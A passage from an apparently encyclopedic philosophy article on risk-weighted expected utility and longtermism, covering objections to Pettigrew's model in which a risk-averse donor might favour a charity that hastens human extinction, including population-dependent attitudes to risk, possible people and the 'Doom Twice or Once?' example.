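| Bold child, r(x) = √x | 5.1 | 4.1 |

Both attitudes favour the suburb by one unit, as any other would, because the suburb offers the same chances of better lives. But under the repair you compare the suburb's −4, by the timid child's attitude, with the city's 4.1, by the bold child's, so you would settle in the city. For the repair to favour the suburb, the suburb would have to improve each outcome by more than about 9.1 units, nearly half the difference between a very happy life and a very unhappy one. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that under the repair your attitude to risk changes from one option to the next. REU does not allow this, since it requires a single risk function for all the options in a choice.

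Bykvist accepts a verdict of the same form about well-being. In one of his cases, a person could live either of two lives. She would be neutral about the first while living it and would like the second while living it, but whichever she lived, she would prefer the first. Bykvist thinks the second life is better for her because she would like it while living it. This is defensible if liking a life is what makes it good. But an attitude to risk, as Buchak understands it, is a judgement about how to pursue good outcomes and does not make them better. The figures of 11, −9, 10 and −10 already measure how well the children's lives go, and growing up bold adds nothing to them. So the repair can give the right verdict about the novelist and still fail for attitudes to risk.

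In a note, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention other solutions that they do not examine. We could use the attitudes people have now, the attitudes they actually have, or the attitudes that do not depend on our choice. Bykvist's discussion of well-being suggests a problem with using actual attitudes. If "actual" means whatever attitudes result from our choice, the original puzzle returns. If it means only the attitudes that exist in the world as it really is, a child who is never conceived has no attitude to consult.

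The other two solutions would at least give consistent answers, and both would favour the suburb, because any single attitude does. However, if Parfit is right about how quickly a policy changes who is born, the existence of almost everyone born more than two centuries from now depends on what we choose, so attitudes that do not depend on our choice will mostly be those of people alive now or soon to be born. Using present attitudes has much the same effect. Pettigrew could still hope to reach a risk-averse result this way, since most people today seem to be risk-averse, but he would no longer be deferring to the people with the most at stake.

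### When every possible population would refuse the risk

Pettigrew recognises that different people will exist in each of his four futures, and he expects it to be difficult to say how we should combine their attitudes to risk. His amended principle weights each possible population's attitudes by its likelihood, but this does not remove the difficulty when the likelihoods depend on the choice. Suppose that in "Earlier or Later?" we weight the two children's attitudes by their probabilities alone. The gamble is then worth more than the satisfied life if the probability of the timid child is below about 34%. So if you are fairly sure that you will wait, you should have a child now, but once you are convinced of that, you should wait. Giving the timid child extra weight would lower the 34% threshold, but the instability would remain.

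Pettigrew is certain of a weaker principle, that if we would refuse a risk on behalf of each possible population, supposing it were the only one affected, then we should refuse it when we don't know which population will be affected. It doesn't settle "Earlier or Later?", where the two children's attitudes conflict. But it would avoid the difficulty wherever all the possible populations agree, and the same reasoning gives the right answer in "City or Suburb?", where both children's attitudes favour the suburb.

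Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply, again in a note, that it is unlikely that every possible population will be risk-averse on the whole. They add that even if all were, they would be risk-averse to different degrees, and the puzzles would reappear. They do not argue for the first claim, and the second is true only when the difference in degree leads the populations to favour different options. Suppose that the bold child is risk-averse too, but less so than the timid child, with r(x) = x^1.5. By this child's attitude, the original gamble is worth about −2.9, so both attitudes now favour the satisfied life and you should wait. But if the timid child had an 80% chance of happiness and the satisfied life were worth 4, the gamble would be worth 2.8 by the timid child's attitude and 4.3 by the other's, and the puzzle would return.

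In Pettigrew's model of the two charities, a population favours the Quiet End Foundation if its combined attitude to risk is more cautious than an exponent of about 1.41 represents. If every possible population were that cautious, they would all favour it, however much their attitudes differed. This condition is demanding because it must hold for every possible population over as much as a billion years, and Pettigrew's evidence comes from present-day studies. If a few populations were not cautious enough, there would be no unanimous preference to rely on, and Pettigrew would have to go back to combining the populations' attitudes. An average that gave a small weight to risk-neutral populations would then again favour the Happy Future Fund. The same problem arises when combining attitudes within a population, so a population with a small risk-neutral minority might not be cautious enough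 to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's puzzles may also have less force against Pettigrew's donor than against the parents in their examples, who can predict which choice will produce which attitude. Parfit says that when we cannot predict how a choice will affect who exists, we can reason as if the same people would exist either way. Pettigrew's charities barely change the probability of extinction, and his model gives no reason to think that a donation would make later generations bolder or more timid. The donor could therefore use nearly the same forecast of future attitudes for every option. That forecast might be very poor, but it would not change with the donor's decision enough to matter, except in the unlikely event that the combined attitude was almost exactly on the dividing line. A policy that shaped how later generations grew up would be a harder case.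 Kowalczyk and Venkatesh cautiously conclude that deferring to everyone affected "threatens to become unworkable" when a choice affects future people.

### People who might never exist

Mogensen raises a difficulty that would arise even if everyone had the same attitude to risk. He thinks respect requires a method that starts with each person's risk-weighted expected welfare, which is REU with the person's own welfare as the utility. To calculate it, we need to know how well off the person would be in every outcome an option might have. Someone who does not exist in one of those outcomes has no level of welfare there, so their risk-weighted expected welfare is undefined, and this is true of almost everyone in the distant future.

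Ordinary expected welfare is also undefined for such people, but this is not a problem for a risk-neutral utilitarian. When the population is fixed, adding up each person's expected welfare gives the same answer as calculating the expected total, so a utilitarian can use the total instead. The total is defined in every outcome, whoever exists. With a risk-averse function, the total cannot replace the person-by-person calculation.

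Mogensen considers several ways to avoid this problem. One is to say that people who do not exist have a welfare of zero. Several philosophers accept this, and Mogensen admits that it would undermine his argument. But he finds it incredible that a non-existent person has a level of welfare, any more than a height or weight. Another is to consult only the attitudes of people who are certain to exist, and to leave our reasons concerning everyone else to a more impersonal part of morality. He thinks this is perfectly reasonable, but it would make respect for attitudes to risk largely irrelevant to the long-run future.

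A third proposal is to calculate each person's risk-weighted expected welfare on the assumption that they exist. We list the possible populations, add up the scores of the people in each one, and apply REU again to the uncertainty about which population there will be. Mogensen tests this with an example he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson. There are three equally likely states, and everybody's risk function is r(x) = x². Gambles G and H differ only in what happens to Csaba in the third state.

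| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | does not exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba under G | 0 | 0 | does not exist |
| Csaba under H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under G, each state has a different population, so once we know who exists, we know how well off everyone is. The totals are 4, 10 and 10. The chance of getting 10 is two thirds, which has a weight of 4/9, so G scores 4 + 4/9 × 6, or 6.67.

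Under H, the same three people exist in states 2 and 3, so the proposal treats those states as one possibility. If that population exists, Afryea has an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 2.5 to her. Beom-seok's chance is also worth 2.5, and Csaba's even chance of 1 or 0 is worth 0.25. These add up to 5.25, so H scores 4 + 4/9 × 1.25, or about 4.56. Adding a life worth living, with no effect on anyone else, lowers the score by about two units.

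The fall comes from grouping the two states together. Afryea and Beom-seok's fortunes offset each other, so their combined welfare is 10 in both states. Under H, the proposal reduces the value of each person's prospect for risk before adding them up, so it doesn't take this offsetting into account. In expected utility theory, we can group states in this way without changing the answer, and H beats G by 8.33 to 8. REU has to work from fully specified outcomes. Applying it directly to the totals of 4, 10 and 11 under H gives a score of 6.78, which is slightly higher than G's, as it should be.

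This rules out one way of extending the principle to people who might not exist. Mogensen leaves open whether another way could work, but he knows of no principle that gives acceptable results here and also respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed.

Mogensen's objection is independent of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's. In "City or Suburb?", whichever child you have is certain to exist once you have chosen where to live, so that child's risk-weighted expected welfare is well defined. The problem arises because the two children have different attitudes to risk. In Williamson's example, everyone has the same attitude, and the problem arises because Beom-seok and Csaba might not exist. If all future people were sure to share one known attitude, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's puzzles would disappear, but Mogensen's would remain. Non-existent people having a welfare of zero would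 remove Mogensen's puzzle without removing theirs.

The objections also threaten different versions of the argument for caution. Pettigrew applies REU to total welfare, which is defined no matter who exists. If he is right in *Utilitarianism and risk* that the only thing we have to justify to the people affected is our choice of risk function, Mogensen's point about undefined welfare does not apply to him. He would still have to say which possible people are owed that justification, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples cause difficulty there. Buchak's original Risk Principle is less vulnerable to those examples, because its default attitude is the same whatever we choose. But her defence of it appeals to what each individual could reasonably reject, and Mogensen's objection targets that way of reasoning about people who might never exist.

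## Whether risk aversion would favour hastening extinction

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that even if a donor is significantly risk-averse, whether out of deference to other people or by temperament, it does not follow that the donor should work to hasten extinction. They arrange the four futures in Pettigrew's model roughly as follows.

| | Humanity survives | Humanity soon dies out |
|---|---|---|
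| Best | Long happy | |
| In between | Middling | Extinction |
| Worst | Long miserable | |

Pettigrew's two charities make extinction either more or less likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that a donor who fears a long miserable future could also make a long future less likely to be miserable, by working against the things that might make it so. Their examples are permanent totalitarianism and lasting moral atrocities such as factory farming, war and poverty.

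They say that, for a given cut in the probability of a long miserable future, it is better to shift that probability to the better futures than to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. The chance of avoiding misery is the same either way, but the chance of getting something better than extinction is higher if the probability goes to the better futures. A risk function always rises with probability, so REU must rank the shift to better futures higher.

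The comparison is more lopsided with Pettigrew's numbers. For each unit of probability that the Quiet End Foundation takes from the miserable future, it takes about ten million from the middling one. With r(x) = x^1.5, the loss of better futures reduces its gain from 15.2 million units to 8.9 million. A charity that worked only on misery would therefore match the Foundation with about 59% of the Foundation's effect on misery, which means reducing the probability of the long miserable future by one part in 170,000. With r(x) = x², it would need 90% of the effect, or one part in 110,000.

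Whether a donation could achieve even that is an empirical question, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh say only that the direct approach might be more effective. They do think it is more feasible, more palatable and more likely to benefit people alive today. But they also raise a reply the other side could make, which is that extinction is permanent, whereas tyranny can return after people overthrow it and would have many chances to do so over a billion years. A charity that made tyranny less likely this century might barely change its probability over the whole future.

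### How stable the result is

Pettigrew considers something close to the first objection when he tests his model. He supposes that both charities spend part of the donation on improving the future if humanity survives, which in effect doubles the probability of the long happy future and makes the long miserable one n times less likely. With r(x) = x^1.5, the Happy Future Fund moves ahead almost as soon as n exceeds 1. With r(x) = x^1.7, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead until n is nearly 5, and with r(x) = x² it is still ahead at n = 9. Pettigrew concludes that, for the most cautious of these donors, longtermists would have to shift very dramatically towards improving the future before their charity came out ahead.

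This does not answer the objection, because both charities improve the future equally. The test shows whether a donor who has already secured that improvement should also make extinction more or less likely. It leaves out a charity that improves the future without changing the chance of extinction. With r(x) = x² and n = 9, the improvement is worth about 1.8 trillion units, while the choice between the two charities is worth less than half a million. Nearly all the value in the test comes from assuming that a donation can make a miserable future nine times less likely, which no real donation could do.

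Pettigrew's result is more robust to other changes. If r(x) = x^k with k at least 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead whatever the initial probability of extinction. It also stays ahead if a donation changes that probability by as little as one in ten million or as much as one in a hundred.

The probability of the long miserable future, one in ten million in the model, matters more. With r(x) = x^1.5, the Quiet End Foundation loses its lead if this probability is below about one in 24 million. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that the probability might be a thousand or even a million times lower than Pettigrew assumed, partly because a regime with total control over its subjects could just as well make them happy. Pettigrew agreed that the result is fairly sensitive to this, but said that more risk-averse donors would favour extinction at even lower probabilities.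 In his model, though, no donor within Buchak's limit on reasonable caution favours extinction once the probability falls below about one in a hundred million. Extinction also gives up the middling future, which is about 99% likely, and reasonable caution discounts such a probable outcome very little. If the reader's figures are right, no reasonable donor in the model should favour the Quiet End Foundation.

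Pettigrew also varies his assumptions about value. Counting animals or artificial minds adds happiness to the long happy future and suffering to the long miserable one, so it leaves the result unchanged or strengthens it. Achievements in art and science might add value to the happy future without making the miserable one worse. With r(x) = x^1.5, he finds that the ranking would reverse if these achievements multiplied the happy future's value by more than about 2.5, although the limit calculated from the model's figures is closer to 2.9. With r(x) = x^1.6, even multiplying that value by eight would not reverse the ranking.

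Another possible change is to deny that creating happy people makes the world better. Someone who denied this but still thought it bad to create miserable people would have a stronger reason to favour extinction, because nothing would offset the misery. In *Transfinitely Transitive Value* (2021), however, Kowalczyk argues that adding good lives makes things better, adding bad lives makes them worse, and adding neutral lives makes no difference. He does so by extending requirements such as transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C) to infinite sequences of comparisons. He and Venkatesh do not use this argument in their reply to Pettigrew, but it seems to imply that losing a long happy future is part of what would make extinction bad, even though the people in that future would never exist. It equally implies that preventing a long miserable future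 is good. The argument thus supports the ranking of outcomes that Pettigrew grants to longtermists, but leaves open how to weigh those outcomes under risk.

### Ways of bringing extinction about

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that anybody could bring about the peaceful end that the Quiet End Foundation seeks, because so many people want children. They cite Les Knight, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who admits that such an end would require everyone on Earth to comply, without a single accident. Many people also expect high-fertility groups to eventually reverse a voluntary population decline, although Kowalczyk and Venkatesh cite demographic work that disputes this.

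Any realistic attempt to hasten extinction would involve violence or large-scale destruction, and it might well fall short of extinction. The survivors would live in a damaged world with less international cooperation, which makes a long miserable future more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh make the same point about advanced AI, which might disempower humanity without driving it extinct. They allow that extinction sooner might be better than extinction later if those were our options, but they deny that they are.

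In Pettigrew's model, with r(x) = x^1.5, the Quiet End Foundation's advantage over the status quo disappears if its work is even one seventeen-millionth as likely to cause a long miserable future as to cause extinction. With r(x) = x², the figure is one eleven-millionth. It is hard to believe that a violent attempt to end humanity would carry so small a risk of causing such a future.

Side effects could also count against the Happy Future Fund. In the January 2022 version, Pettigrew observes that research meant to guard against disasters can make them easier to cause, and he mentions work on viruses, nuclear safety and AI safety. Somebody who used such research to gain a dangerous enough weapon could hold whole societies to ransom. When a donor gives so much weight to the worst outcome, tiny, unmeasurable effects on its probability can decide between charities.

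### Doom Twice or Once?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also identify a consequence of REU that strengthens the case for hastening extinction. People who think humanity's future may be bad still have reasons to wait, since they could learn more about how good that future is likely to be, and humanity might gain the ability to prevent terrible things elsewhere in the universe. Philosophers already knew that REU can make it rational to turn down free information. Buchak defends this by arguing that information may be misleading. "Doom Twice or Once?" shows that REU can also make it rational to turn down a useful ability, which carries no risk of misleading anyone.

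The deliberately unrealistic example has two inhabited planets, ours and another. There is a 30% chance that all civilisations become dystopias and a 70% chance that they all become utopias. A utopia has a utility of 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. With r(x) = x², one planet's prospects score 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 100, or −2, which is slightly worse than extinction. Humanity can die out now, or wait to see whether it becomes able to reach the other planet and end its civilisation too. It has a 50% chance of gaining that ability.

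| Plan | Chance of a dystopia | Chance of a utopia | REU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both planets extinct for certain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Humanity dies out now | 30% | 70% | −2 |
| Both civilisations continue | 30% | 70% | −4 |
| Humanity waits, then ends both if it can | 15% | 35% | −15.5 |

Waiting gives an even chance of replacing the other planet's gamble, worth −2, with extinction, worth 0. REU values waiting far below both, whereas expected utility theory always values an even mixture of two prospects halfway between them, which would make waiting better than the gamble. Waiting halves the chances of both dystopia and utopia, but the weight of the dystopia falls from 0.51 to about 0.28, while the weight of the utopia falls from 0.49 to about 0.12. The extra outcome in the middle, in which both planets are extinct, takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

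So a risk-averse supporter of extinction could reject the advice to wait. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh contrast this with the philosopher Bernard Williams's suggestion that anybody who really took on all the suffering in the world would annihilate this planet and any others like it. Wanting to prevent great suffering gives humanity a reason to survive until it can prevent suffering elsewhere, but wanting to avoid great risks may not. They leave open whether this is a weighty reason to abandon REU.

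The loss from waiting depends on what humanity would later choose. If it became able to reach the other planet, it would compare 0 with −2 and end the civilisation there. But if humanity could make a binding promise now to spare the other planet, it could wait, die out later and leave that planet with its original chances, so waiting would also score −2. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do not discuss such a promise. The promise would remove the reason to hurry but give no reason to wait, because humanity would gain nothing from an ability it had promised not to use.

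Promises of this kind are plausible in ordinary politics. Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, notes that some philosophers think it irrational to stick to a plan one no longer prefers. But a legislature can get the same result by removing the tempting option in advance, for example by outlawing interference with the central bank's interest rate.

### Preventing extinction or improving the future

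Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's objections support making the future better if humanity survives. They give little support to preventing extinction, because a donor with r(x) = x^1.5 still ranks the Happy Future Fund below doing nothing. If Pettigrew's model is roughly right, a risk-averse donor should support neither charity and should instead look for ways to make a terrible future less likely.

For such a donor, it matters whether "improving the future" means preventing a miserable future or making a happy one more likely. On a risk-neutral calculation, moving probability from the long miserable future to the middling one gains about as much as moving the same probability from the middling future to the long happy one. With r(x) = x^1.5, preventing misery is worth about 300 times as much, and with r(x) = x² about 100,000 times. Pettigrew reports that Buchak reached a related conclusion in a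 2019 lecture. She argued that we are morally required to put preventing extinction ahead of improving the health of people alive today, but to put their health ahead of improving the chances of a wonderful long-term future. She presumably ranks preventing extinction so high because extinction is the worst outcome in her comparison.

Risk aversion does not always make a far-sighted person more cautious. Stefánsson considers a policy with an even chance of gaining two units of wellbeing or losing one. With r(x) = x², one policy scores −0.25, so a planner should reject it. Three independent policies together score about 0.09, so the planner should accept them, because gains on some can partly offset losses on others. If all three are certain to succeed or fail together, they score −0.75. Stefánsson concludes that considering the long term supports taking more social risks, provided that the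 risks are sufficiently independent, the possible losses are modest and people can stop a policy that turns out badly.

He does not extend this to catastrophic risks. Extinction would end the series of gambles, so a planner who expects the series to go well has more to lose from extinction than one who looks only a short way ahead. Pettigrew's donor also thinks a long happy future is much likelier than a long miserable one, but worries more about the small chance of misery. The two extreme futures largely decide the result in Pettigrew's model, and in each, most lives go the same way for a billion years, as if a single coin toss decided every generation's luck. If the fortunes of different centuries were largely independent and good on average, they would tend to even out, and a risk-averse donor would have much less reason to fear survival. This suggests that the donor should care especially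 about preventing tyranny that nobody could later undo.

Some longtermists have moved towards similar priorities for other reasons. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a shift over the last few years from preventing extinction to preventing outcomes such as extreme concentrations of power. The possible causes she lists include better prospects for making AI systems share human goals, the pace of AI progress and the state of American government. She is unsure how far the shift is justified. She thinks the effects of most attempts to influence the distant future fade, whereas extinction clearly lasts. But she accepts that advanced AI might make a dictatorship permanent, and that preventing extinction now achieves little if humanity dies out a few decades later.

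The longtermist philosopher William MacAskill replied to Hutchinson that humanity would survive in most cases where AI disempowers it, which supports Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's remark about AI. He gave a less than 1% chance that something before 2100 will prevent life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that something will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation. He also reported a survey from a meeting in February 2026, in which participants ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power as the top priority, ahead of misaligned AI, with biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that they might not be representative.

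Neither Hutchinson nor MacAskill appeals to risk aversion. Their reasons concern which outcomes are likely and which effects would last, so a risk-neutral donor could accept them. Preventing extinction may still be easier to organise. A participant in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) expected it to attract a broader coalition than work to change humanity's long-term course.

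### Reception

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's paper has received little published discussion, and one index of philosophical work counted a single citation in September 2025. They thank Pettigrew for his comments, but his article in the same issue does not respond to their objections. In it, he adds that people who doubt we can give these futures precise probabilities should still accept his result, because it holds across a wide range of probabilities. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's first objection casts doubt on this argument, which would fail if the range included probabilities of misery low enough to reverse the ranking.

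One reader of Pettigrew's argument objected online that the main reason to accept REU is that it matches how people feel about risk, yet most people would think it insane to destroy the world to avoid a one-in-ten-million chance of a terrible future. Pettigrew agreed that they probably would, but said that expected utility theory fares no better, because most people would also refuse to let a million people die for a 1 in 10¹⁴ increase in the chance that humanity survives for a billion years.
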